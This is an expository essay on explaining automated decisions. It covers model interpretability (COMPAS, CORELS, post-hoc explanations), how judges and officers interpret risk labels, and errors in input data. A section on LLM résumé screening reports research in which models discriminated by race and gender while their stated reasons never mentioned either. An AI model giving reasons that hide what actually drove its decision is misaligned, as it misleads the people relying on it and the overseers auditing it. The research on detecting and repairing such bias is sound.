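# What should be explained in an automated decision: the model, how people read its output, or the data it is given

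## What happens in an automated decision, and which parts of it could be explained

An automated decision is a decision about a person that an organisation bases wholly or partly on a computer system's output. Banks make such decisions when they grant or refuse credit, welfare offices when they check claims, and judges when they consult a risk score before setting bail. The system may be a large statistical model. It may also be a few predefined rules with no AI, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Many people hold that the organisation owes the affected person an explanation, and several legal systems grant a right to one, though lawyers dispute its scope. There is much less agreement about whether the explanation should describe the calculation, how staff read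 the result, or the records that went in.

### From past records to a decision

Most of these systems start from records of past cases, the training data. For a bank these are the files of former borrowers: what the bank knew about each of them on the day they applied, and whether they later repaid or defaulted. That last item is the label, the quantity that the model will learn to predict. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, describe the usual learning step as a search through a family of possible rules for the one with the smallest average error on the training data. If h is a rule, x_i the facts about past borrower i, y_i that borrower's label and l a measure of how badly a prediction misses, the computer looks for the h that minimises

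(1/n) × Σ l(h(x_i), y_i)

The model is the rule with the lowest error among those the computer tries. People shape it beforehand by choosing the records, the family of rules, the measure of error and the label. The label is often a compromise. For instance, developers who want to predict crime have no direct measurements of it, so they train on arrests.

The finished model needs facts about a new person, called the case data. For a loan, these might be the applicant's answers on a form and a payment history from a credit bureau. The model turns them into an output, typically a score. In the setting of *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a fixed threshold on the score then determines who receives the loan. Elsewhere, a member of staff reads the score, perhaps alongside other documents, and decides. A refused applicant borrows at a worse rate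 or goes without, and the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid, so its records for the next model lack that outcome.

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same sequence for a public employment service. An algorithm takes features of a job seeker, such as age, gender and care duties, predicts the chance of finding work, and recommends a treatment, for example a training course. A caseworker reviews the recommendation and may change it. The paper distinguishes four things that could be explained, each wider than the last: the prediction, the recommendation, the treatment the caseworker applies, and the resulting change in society. It notes that most published explanation methods stop at the recommendation.

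### Explaining a prediction and explaining a decision

Explaining how a model produces a prediction is therefore a different task from explaining how an organisation reaches a decision. The two are easy to confuse, partly because computer scientists and lawyers use the word "decision" differently. Kirat and colleagues give the example of a bank employee handling a credit application. To a computer scientist, the algorithm makes a decision when it computes the credit score. The employee receives that score as a recommendation and makes the "final decision" to lend or refuse. The law on explaining algorithms mostly concerns the final decision.

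*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) puts the same point in symbols. The model is a function f that turns its features into a prediction, ŷ = f(x_AI). The human has a decision rule that turns the prediction and the facts of the case into an action, a = f^H(x, ŷ). Those facts may include some the model never receives, such as what a clinician sees in the patient. The paper defines an explanation as a function of only the model's features and its prediction. Two loan officers with different decision rules would therefore get the same explanation for the same applicant, even though one might lend and the other refuse.

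Tschiatschek and colleagues tested how much difference the human's rule can make, using a standard set of 506 housing records. They trained a model to sort the records by house price, with two penalties that discouraged it from favouring areas by racial make-up or by property tax. They found that a wide range of other weightings of those penalties would change at most 1% of the decisions. An overseer who may alter only one decision in a hundred can therefore pursue rather different aims from those of the people who chose the algorithm. When the researchers corrected the model's recommendations to match the true outcomes in the data, fairness by their own measure got worse, which they attributed to bias in the dataset. The overseer in these tests was a second classifier or a random correction. No caseworkers took part, so the results concern what a human in that position could do, and real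 caseworkers may behave quite differently.

### One loan refusal

Suppose a bank estimates the probability p that an applicant will default with this model, whose numbers are invented:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

z = −2.0 + 0.5 × (missed payments) + 0.6 × (moved home in the last year)

The second line adds up points, and the first converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with no missed payments and no recent move has z = −2.0 and a probability of default of about 0.12. The applicant's file records two missed payments and one move, so z = −2.0 + 1.0 + 0.6 = −0.4, and p is about 0.40. Instead of that number, the loan officer sees the words "high risk", which the screen shows for anyone above 0.35, and refuses the application.

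| Missed payments on file | Moved in the last year | z | p | Screen shows "high risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | −0.4 | 0.40 | yes |
| 1 | yes | −0.9 | 0.29 | no |
| 2 | no | −1.0 | 0.27 | no |
| 3 | no | −0.5 | 0.38 | yes |

A data scientist might explain the bank's refusal by saying that the weights 0.5 and 0.6 turned two missed payments and a move into 0.40, which is above the cutoff. This is a correct explanation of the model.

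A colleague of the officer might answer instead that the officer's interpretation of the output needs explaining. If the model's estimates match what happens, about 60% of applicants with this score repay, yet the officer treated "high risk" as a refusal. Refusing might have been sensible. If a bank gains G when a borrower repays and loses L when one defaults, it should lend at p = 0.40 only if 0.6 × G is more than 0.4 × L, which means the gain from a good loan must be more than two thirds of the loss from a bad one. For an ordinary unsecured loan it rarely is. But this depends on the bank's margins, and neither the model's weights nor the words "high risk" include those margins, so the officer may never have considered them.

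The applicant has found that a former lender mistakenly recorded one of the payments as missed. Without that error, z falls to −0.9 and p to about 0.29, and the warning disappears. An officer who simply follows the screen would have approved the loan. This explanation concerns the inputs, specifically the case data, since none of it depends on how the bank trained the model.

All three accounts of the refusal are true, and each suggests a different fix: new weights, better guidance for the officer, or a corrected file. The accounts also overlap. A letter that names "two missed payments" as the main factor describes the model, but it would probably also lead the applicant to discover the error in the file. A letter that mentions only a low score would not help the applicant find it.

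Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, ask why a certain car is red. One could answer that it reflects light of a certain wavelength, that somebody painted it, or that the dealer had no other colour left. Each is a reason, but whether it explains anything depends on who is asking and what they want to do with the answer. "The algorithm outputted a no" is likewise a reason for a loan refusal, but on their view it explains about as much as a parent's "because I said so". They require an explanation to be relevant to the purpose of the question and to let the hearer act in a more informed way. They also hold that it need only be approximately true, which is harder to accept when the hearer plans to use it to contest a decision.

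### Kinds of explanation

The invented loan model is an interpretable model because a person with a calculator can follow it from inputs to output. Many models in use have far too many terms for that, and others are closed to outsiders because a company owns them. For these, developers use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. It may be a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output. In the loan case, the missed payments added 1.0 to z and the move added 0.6, and anyone can read those shares directly from such a simple formula. It may also be a counterfactual explanation, such as "without the recent move, the screen would not have shown a warning". With a complicated model, the separate method has to estimate the shares or the counterfactual, and its account may not match how the model works.

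*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) treats readability as a spectrum that depends on the reader's background knowledge as well as on the model. It uses decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, to show that a model can be transparent without being understood. A reader can inspect every branch of a tree, but may understand very little if there are thousands of them.

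An explanation can also cover one case or the whole system. For one case, explaining the model means showing the sum that led to 0.40. For the model as a whole, it means stating the rule that the warning appears for anyone with three or more missed payments, or with two and a recent move. Similarly, an explanation of the officer's part can give the reason for this refusal or how often officers refuse after a warning, and an explanation of the inputs can identify this false entry or give the rate of false entries across all files. The guidance *What goes into an explanation?* from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, makes a related distinction between the outcome of a particular decision and the process by which an organisation designed and ran the system. Its "data explanation" therefore includes both the facts used about one person and the steps taken to check the quality of the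 training data.

### Who wants to know

The affected person usually wants to know whether the refusal was a mistake and, if not, what to do differently next time. For the loan applicant, the false entry matters most. The ICO gives incorrect input data as a ground for challenge. Where a person took a meaningful part in the decision, it also expects the organisation to explain how and why that person reached their judgement. Researchers have often guessed at what affected people need, but in *Information That Matters* (2024), participants with no AI background asked questions about a system and received spoken answers.

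The decision-maker, here a loan officer, has to act before anyone knows how the loan will turn out. The officer needs to know how far to rely on the warning, so a repayment rate of 60% is more useful to them than the model's weights. An auditor looks across thousands of cases for patterns that no single file could reveal, such as false entries that cluster in one neighbourhood. A court later has to settle whether the refusal was lawful, so it needs reasons it can test against evidence. *Lost in Translation*, a paper on the legal role of explanations, connects giving reasons to the affected person with due process and respect for human agency, and identifies different aims for the decision-maker. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) has a longer list of stakeholders, which separates data subjects from decision subjects. This distinction is useful because the former borrowers whose records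 trained the model also have an interest, even if they never apply for another loan.

### Was it the officer's decision?

Several legal duties depend on whether a decision is solely automated or made by a person who uses the system's output, which is called decision support. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO expects the human to review the decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. A manager who checks the clocking-in records before warning a late employee is meaningfully involved. A bank's decision to raise a credit limit in real time is solely automated if staff look at the case only when the customer complains.

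A decision can count as solely automated even when an employee is involved. EU guidelines that the Spanish data protection authority quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* treat a decision this way if someone routinely applies computer-generated profiles without actually influencing the result. The EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation" when people decide under the influence of a system's recommendations. It cites the police in Durham, England, who from 2017 had a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the tool. Organisations can also misjudge whether their own decisions are solely automated. After speaking with 30 employers, the ICO concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated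 decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links the EU's restriction on such decisions to an 825 million euro fine for Uber.

If the loan officer opens the file, weighs the move against a steady income and sometimes lends despite the warning, the bank has a decision-support system. If the officer refuses the loan after every warning, the officer adds little more than a signature. Even a good explanation of the formula would not show which of these happens.

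Disclosing everything, including the model's weights, the officer's habits and the error rate in the files, would cost a bank money and might expose trade secrets, and few applicants would read it. Lawmakers therefore have to choose what an organisation must explain. Some people would start with the model, others with the way people read its output or with the data. Others doubt that the law should demand an explanation of how the bank reached a refusal. They would rather make the bank show that the refusal was justified, or let outsiders test the system.

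## The case for explaining the model itself

People who would explain the model first argue that a correct output can come from a bad rule. Suppose two banks refuse the same applicant, who has missed several payments and would in fact default. One bank's model gave a poor score because of the missed payments, the other because the applicant lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood. Both predictions were accurate, but the second bank has done something wrong, and it will do the same to neighbours who always pay on time. Neither the refusal nor the applicant's later history would reveal this.

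Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, illustrate this with human examples. A dishonest doctor orders needless tests for the fee, and one of them happens to find a tumour. The patient benefits, but the doctor still deserves blame. They also imagine a racist judge who gives Black defendants long sentences, citing a lack of remorse each time, but never cites it against white defendants. Each ruling looks proper when read alone. In their view, the law accepts a judge's stated reasons because nobody, perhaps including the judge, can find out the real ones. People can find out the real reasons for a decision made by a simple enough algorithm, so Babic and Cohen see no excuse for accepting a substitute.

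### What inspection can reveal

A model may rely on information that the law forbids it to use, such as race or a proxy for it, or on information irrelevant to the question. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network that read chest X-rays and had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identifies the type of X-ray machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can help predict illness without showing anything about the lungs. A model like this may score well but become less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment.

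Inspection also helps developers find ordinary mistakes. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by 1% at most. The team made larger gains by reading a model, noticing something that made no sense, and then correcting the data or dropping a false assumption. Doctors caught a dangerous fault in a pneumonia risk model the same way, by reading its terms.

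For the affected person, the main use of an explanation is to challenge the decision or to plan for the next one. Babic and Cohen invent a law school that admits anyone for whom

(LSAT score)/100 + (grade average)/2 > 3.5

where the LSAT is the American law school admission test, with a top score of 180, and grades run up to 4.0. A student with perfect grades can work out that a score just above 150 will do. A rejected student can check the sum, or argue that the school should weigh grades more heavily. This only works if the stated rule is the real one. Babic and Cohen compare two pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of thick cloud but tells the follower it was because of the distance between them, the follower will misjudge the next cloud and they may collide. A borrower who pays off a debt that had no influence on the refusal has a similar problem, with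 less at stake.

### Consent and trust

Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the duty to explain on the consent a person gives when handing over data. Consent normally rests on an explanation given in advance, such as a surgeon's fairly complete description of an operation. A company that trains models on personal data cannot give a comparable explanation, because it does not yet know which facts the model will use or what it will infer from them. Consenting is therefore reasonable only if the person has grounds to trust the company when something unforeseen happens. Kim and Routledge argue that a company gives such grounds by being ready to explain itself afterwards, and that it commits itself to doing so by asking for consent.

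They derive two rights from this. The first lets a person harmed by a decision ask what happened and why. Their example is Jamie Hansson, who applied for an Apple credit card in 2019. Her husband's limit was twenty times higher than hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner in the card, said it did not base decisions on gender. Neither answer told her what had produced her limit. They think compensation alone would not be enough, because without an account of the error nobody can tell who should correct what, and a sincere apology includes such an account. The second right lets people who have not been harmed, including those whose data only helped train the model, ask for updates on how the company uses their data. They argue that trust should change with the evidence, and that people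 who cannot ask may never discover they were harmed.

Kim and Routledge do not demand the code, but for a model that adds up weighted facts, they would have the company name the facts with the largest weights and the facts that contributed most to a particular person's result. The two sets can differ. In the invented loan model, a recent move has a larger weight than a missed payment, but the applicant's two missed payments together counted for more.

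The argument from trust has a limit, which its authors partly acknowledge. They write that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where an organisation does not need consent. No court asks defendants whether they agree to a risk score, and a person who depends on a benefit can hardly refuse the terms. The argument is therefore strongest in commercial dealings. For bail and welfare, the case for explanation has to rest on finding errors and forbidden factors and on the right to challenge a decision.

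### Three different demands

"Explain the model" can mean that an organisation should disclose the model's formula or code. It can also mean that the organisation should use only interpretable models, a stricter requirement because it limits what the organisation may build. Or it can mean that experts should examine the internals of a complex network to find out what it represents and which of those representations affect the output.

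Rudin notes that a model can be a "black box" because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. Disclosure deals with secrecy. Publishing a short formula solves most of the problem, but publishing a network with billions of weights gives the affected person a very long list of numbers, and the EU's highest court has ruled that handing over an algorithm is not enough. The other two demands address complexity. Rudin would avoid it, while researchers who study models' internals accept it and try to understand it.

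### COMPAS and a list of three rules

Rudin's main example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial score that US courts and parole boards widely use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Experts designed it from surveys, without machine learning, and it uses more than 130 factors. The company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Judging from the documentation, Rudin thinks COMPAS would be an interpretable model if the company published the formula.

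She sets it against a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest within two years, and this is all of it:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
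- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions, both for people who were arrested again and for people who were not. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of past cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but the algorithm can rule out most of them without testing each one, and it found the best list for these data in under a minute.

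Anyone can see the objection to this list, which predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a woman of the same age with the same record. A defence lawyer could raise that immediately, and the developers could rerun the search after removing sex, which Rudin describes as an optional input. An interpretable model can still be unfair, but people can see its rules when they argue about whether it is fair.

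The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's model could approximate the scores without using the same information. If the company behind COMPAS had published the formula, anyone could have checked whether it used race.

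The length of the COMPAS survey also makes errors more likely, because staff enter the answers by hand. If they have a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 entries, the chance that a survey contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. Rudin reports that such mistakes have sometimes determined bail decisions. The three rules need only age, sex and a count of prior offences, so there is much less case data to get wrong.

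Rudin also argues more generally against keeping a complex model and adding a post-hoc explanation. An explanation that matched the model in every case could make the predictions itself, and nobody would need the model. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes one case in ten, and the people affected cannot tell whether their case is one of those.

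### Whether simple models are less accurate

Rudin argues that a model simple enough to read can predict as well as a complex one, at least for data arranged in meaningful columns such as income, age or number of convictions, though many developers believe otherwise. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that told entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then to explain it. An interpretable model did as well as the black boxes and won one of the prizes. Rudin also cites studies in which simple and complex methods predicted reoffending about equally well under many definitions of it.

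Rudin's proposed explanation for this is the "Rashomon set", the set of all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. A limited number of records is usually not enough to tell these models apart. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is a theory, and it does not guarantee a simple model for any given problem.

The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence on this point than its fame suggests. COMPAS is secret and long, but it is not the kind of complex learned model people mean when they discuss a trade-off. Matching it with three rules shows that a court gains little from paying for a secret questionnaire, but leaves open whether a complex model could beat those rules. The FICO result is more relevant because the contestants were trying to build the best predictor they could.

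Babic and Cohen accept that the trade-off is real in some settings. Requiring interpretability limits the choice to a smaller set of models, and the best of these may be worse than the best overall. This is likely to matter for images or genetic data, where there can be millions of inputs and a single one, such as the brightness of a pixel, means nothing to a reader. They also report Rudin's counterexamples and treat the extent of the trade-off as unsettled. The two arguments are compatible, because Babic and Cohen's is about the best models that could exist, while Rudin's is about the models that a bank can find with the records it has. For loan files and criminal records, the evidence suggests that whoever wants a complex model should have to justify it. Rudin has less evidence for medical scans. Her group has built image networks that classify a bird by comparing its parts with typical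 examples, at roughly the accuracy of ordinary networks, but classifying birds is a very different task from diagnosing cancer.

Babic and Cohen reject the apparent compromise of pairing a black box with a post-hoc explanation, which they call "fool's gold". Several simple accounts may imitate the same black box equally well. Suppose one implies that a prisoner would have won parole with a high-school equivalency diploma, and another implies that wearing a blue T-shirt would have been enough. On this view, a plausible explanation can do more harm than an absurd one, because people will dismiss the T-shirt but believe the diploma, even though the method provides no better evidence that the diploma played any part in the decision.

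Babic and Cohen differ from Rudin over policy. Rudin suggests banning black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, or, more mildly, making sellers of black boxes report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Babic and Cohen think a blanket requirement for interpretable models would hold back innovation, and they would make such models a default that an organisation can depart from with good evidence. But for criminal justice and the allocation of donor organs, they would accept a less accurate model, perhaps a much less accurate one, to make the reasons for decisions visible, which Rudin's ban would not require. With organs, lower accuracy could mean that some patients die whom the better model would have saved, and Babic and Cohen give no rule for how much of this harm to accept for the sake of transparency.

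### Inside language models that screen job applicants

Companies now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to read résumés, which are mostly free text. Nobody can write out such a model as a list of rules. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested what examining a model's internals could achieve instead. They took 111 real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. They asked eight models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, whether to interview each person. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement of principles.

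These instructions worked in a bare version of the task, where the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, even though the instructions were still there. With text from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11, and the three commercial models showed race gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

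The models' written reasons did not reveal this. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's name, and none of its reasons mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the model treated a Black woman's government experience as transferable and recommended an interview, but it counted the same experience against a White man with the same résumé and rejected him.

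Karvonen and Marks next changed the models' internals. As a language model reads, it computes a long list of numbers, v, for each piece of text at each of its layers. The researchers averaged these lists over texts about one group, did the same for the other group, and used the difference, after some rescaling, to obtain a direction u that separates the two. They then moved every v to the midpoint b along that direction:

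v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. After the change, the model's numbers no longer differ along the direction associated with race. The researchers did the same for gender. They had found both directions in a separate set of invented scenarios, but the edit worked on the real résumés, cutting the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly White one such as Georgetown.

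They made these edits only in four open models, whose internals anyone can download. The side effects varied.

| Model | Candidates accepted in the realistic task, before and after the edit | Score on a general knowledge test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% → 32.9% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% → 79.3% | 75.7% → 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% → 86.7% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
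| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% → 67.0% | 73.2% → 69.5% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias. That cannot fully explain the result for the smallest model, whose acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Raising a disfavoured group to the level of the favoured one lifts the average by only half the gap, so even a race gap and a gender gap of 12 points each would account for at most 12 points of the rise. The edit evidently also made that model more lenient in general.

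The study is good evidence that the models' internal representation of race influenced their decisions, since neutralising it nearly closed the gap. However, the researchers found the gap by swapping names, which requires no access to the internals. They also tried to predict from the internals which models would be biased, but the results were too uncertain for a firm conclusion. So far, examining models' internals has been more useful for locating and repairing known biases than for discovering unknown ones.

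*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) supports parts of this and disputes others. The researchers gave 29 models invented candidates for 177 occupations. Across the models trained to follow instructions, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, Black candidates were 8% more likely than White ones, and disabled candidates were 6% less likely than those without disabilities. These are relative rates, so they are not directly comparable with the percentage points above. They also compared ten models with their versions from before the training that adapts a model to human preferences. That training had made the advantages about five times larger and more than doubled the disability penalty. In the three model pairs they examined internally, disability also fared worst. An edit aimed only at race and gender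 would not be designed to correct the disability penalty.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) also compared résumés that differed only in the candidate's name, and found that the racial bias changed direction from one generation of models to another. Its size and direction depended on the model, when the developer had trained it and the prompt. An employer therefore cannot assume that the 2025 figures hold for its own model and prompts. Removing the names is not enough either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) used anonymised résumés from Singapore and found that languages, hobbies and volunteering still revealed enough about the candidates to affect the outcome. They add that asking the model to explain its choices may increase the bias.

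Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a direction inside language models that represents how expert a person is. Pushing one small model along this direction raised the share of candidates it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing it the opposite way lowered the share to 24.8%. In a separate task, the three models they studied placed demographic groups at different points along the direction even when the difficulty of the models' written answers hardly varied. If that holds more widely, a model could pass a test of its outputs and still contain a bias that appears under other conditions. But the ranking of the groups differed between models, and all three were small.

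### Trade secrets, gaming and complexity

Companies object that disclosure would let others use their product for free. Rudin concedes that a firm which charges for each prediction could lose its profits if a free rule did the same job, and she sees policy as the only remedy. One possible policy is to pay developers a lump sum for a model that then becomes public. She also argues that secrecy makes the wrong people suffer for mistakes. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a mistyped entry, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Kim and Routledge suggest naming the main factors without their weights, which would protect more of the secret but leave the affected person unable to check the calculation.

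Another worry is that people who know the rule will game it. Rudin answers that a well-designed rule rewards real improvement, so someone who raises their credit score should have become a safer borrower. This is convincing for missed payments but less so for the recent move in the loan example, which an applicant could hide by giving an old address without becoming more likely to repay. Rudin would call that a badly designed model, and perhaps it is, but much of what predicts default can be gamed in the same way. Publishing the rule is even harder to defend in fraud detection, because fraudsters will study it to avoid being caught.

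Babic and Cohen observe that even logistic regression, the type of formula in the loan example, takes some statistical training to follow. A person rarely needs the whole model, however, which reduces this difficulty. Rudin describes a credit model made of many separate grounds for refusal, such as "at least four bad past trades". It might contain hundreds of them, but a refused applicant needs to see only one that applied.

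People who cannot interpret a model themselves can also rely on someone else to do it. The US Food and Drug Administration studies drug trials for patients, and Kim and Routledge would similarly let a government body hold the right to an explanation on the public's behalf. A court could let a defendant's expert examine a formula under a duty of confidentiality, which would also address much of the concern about trade secrets and gaming. Few people would hire a statistician over one refused loan, but a regulator could inspect a model once on behalf of everyone the model scores. All of these arrangements depend on access to the model, and Rudin notes that outsiders may be unable even to run test cases through a secret one.

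Rudin reports from the COMPAS documentation that the score does not account for how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but she suspects that many do not know this. An expert with access to the formula could confirm the omission, but could not tell from the formula whether the judge who set bail had allowed for it.

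## The case for explaining how people interpret the output

Some scholars think it is more important to explain how judges use a risk score than to explain the formula behind it. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan argue that critics have focused on whether risk scores are accurate or biased and have neglected how judges and other officials use them.

The case rests on the difference between an output and a decision. Someone has to choose where to divide the model's scale and what to call each part. A judge, caseworker or loan officer then has to decide what the label means for a particular person, how much weight to give it relative to the rest of the file, and whether to follow it. These choices can all vary while the model stays the same, so nothing inside the model will explain why two people with identical outputs received different decisions.

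The case for explaining how officials interpret the output depends on how often they depart from it. If they nearly always followed it, an explanation of the model would give the affected person most of what they needed to know. The best evidence of what officials do comes from American courts, which keep detailed records and have used risk scores for decades.

### Where "high risk" begins

From March 2011 to mid-2013, court officers in Kentucky scored people after an arrest by asking twelve yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, while a previous felony conviction and the lack of a verified means of support added 1 each. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer then phoned a judge, who decided within minutes whether the defendant would have to post money to leave jail. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges heard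 the risk level but not the score.

In June 2011 the state legislature began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. That covered 90% of cases, although judges had been releasing only about 32% of defendants on those terms. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that to keep the existing rate, the legislature would have recommended release only for scores below 4. The legislature chose scores below 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail. The same twelve questions and points could be used with either cutoff.

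Virginia's legislature wanted to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, so the state's sentencing commission set the cutoff for its risk score to mark off the lowest-risk quarter. A score just above the cutoff did not show that a defendant had reached any particular level of danger. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that statistics cannot settle whether a 20% or a 45% chance of reoffending should count as high. With a lower threshold, courts detain more people who would not have reoffended, and with a higher one they release more people who do.

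The words attached to a score also affect decisions. In a later version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2025) compares defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk. A single point could separate them, for instance because an officer had failed to verify someone's means of support. After the new law, judges received the same recommendation for both groups, but labeling a defendant "low" instead of "moderate" still raised the chance of release without money bail by 9.9 percentage points.

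Officials may also read into a label something that the model never estimated. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a risk score predicts what will happen if the court does not intervene. A high score therefore doesn't show whether intervening would help, though many people treat it as a reason to intervene. Some high-risk defendants would stay out of trouble if the judge required cash bail, while others would commit a new offence either way. Cash bail may also push some low-risk defendants into crime, perhaps because they lose a job while in jail. A judge who takes "high risk" to mean "needs cash bail" has added an assumption about the effect of bail that an explanation of the model would not include.

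### Deference, distrust and selective adherence

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without adequate checking, can cancel the benefit of a better model. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time did worse, spent less time on each candidate and clicked on less of the information than those whose system was right 75% of the time.

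People can also trust a system too little. In another experiment that Buijsman reports, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, then saw the verdict of a system that was 86% accurate and could change their answers. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Their final answers were 53.9% correct, compared with 55.5% for people who had no help. The ICO calls this error "automation-distrust bias" and expects organisations to train staff to avoid both too little trust and too much.

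Telling people how accurate a system is may not help much. Participants in a third study agreed with a model 81% of the time if the researchers had described it as 95% accurate, and 75% of the time if they had described it as 60% accurate. So a very large difference in claimed reliability changed agreement by only six points. (Adding an explanation of the output is a separate remedy, with its own experiments.)

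Selective adherence means following an output when it fits what a person already believes and discounting it otherwise. It is harder to detect than automation bias. A caseworker who accepts every warning about young men and ignores every warning about older women might agree with the system about as often as any colleague. The bias would appear only if someone compared the caseworker's decisions about people who had the same output.

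### One recommendation in many Kentucky courtrooms

Kentucky's new law let Albright make such a comparison. Judges could already hear the risk labels before June 2011, and officers calculated the scores the same way afterwards. The law added a recommendation for low- and moderate-risk cases but not for high-risk ones. For defendants near the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation alone raised the rate of release without money bail from 16% by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. The estimate is a range because the law also made judges consider the labels, which they had apparently done in only about 80% of cases before.

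It may seem odd that advice should matter when it contains no new information about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that it changes who takes the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If a judge detains someone who would have behaved well, nobody ever finds out. In a simplified form of Albright's model, the judge requires money bail when

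(chance of misconduct if released) × (blame for it) > (chance that bail leads to detention) × (cost of detention)

As an invented example, suppose the two chances are 0.2 and 0.5, and the judge puts the blame at 10 and the cost of detention at 3. The left side is 2.0 and the right side is 1.5, so the judge requires money bail. If a recommendation from the legislature lets the judge share the blame, reducing it to 6, the left side drops to 1.2 and the judge releases the same defendant, even though the prediction has not changed. The Kentucky results fit this account but do not prove it, because Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected.

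In the 2024 version of the paper, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law took effect, judges had treated the two groups similarly at low and moderate risk. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their scores were somewhat higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so the score and its inputs could account for only about a third of it.

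Albright's evidence suggests that the racial difference arose mostly because judges in counties with many Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general, rather than because individual judges followed it for white defendants and overrode it for Black ones. When the comparison allows each judge to respond to the law in their own way, the difference shrinks by 75% and is no longer statistically significant. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less. Albright suggests that these judges may have expected less political protection from the recommendation, but the pattern is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural. The 2025 version does not include the racial analysis.

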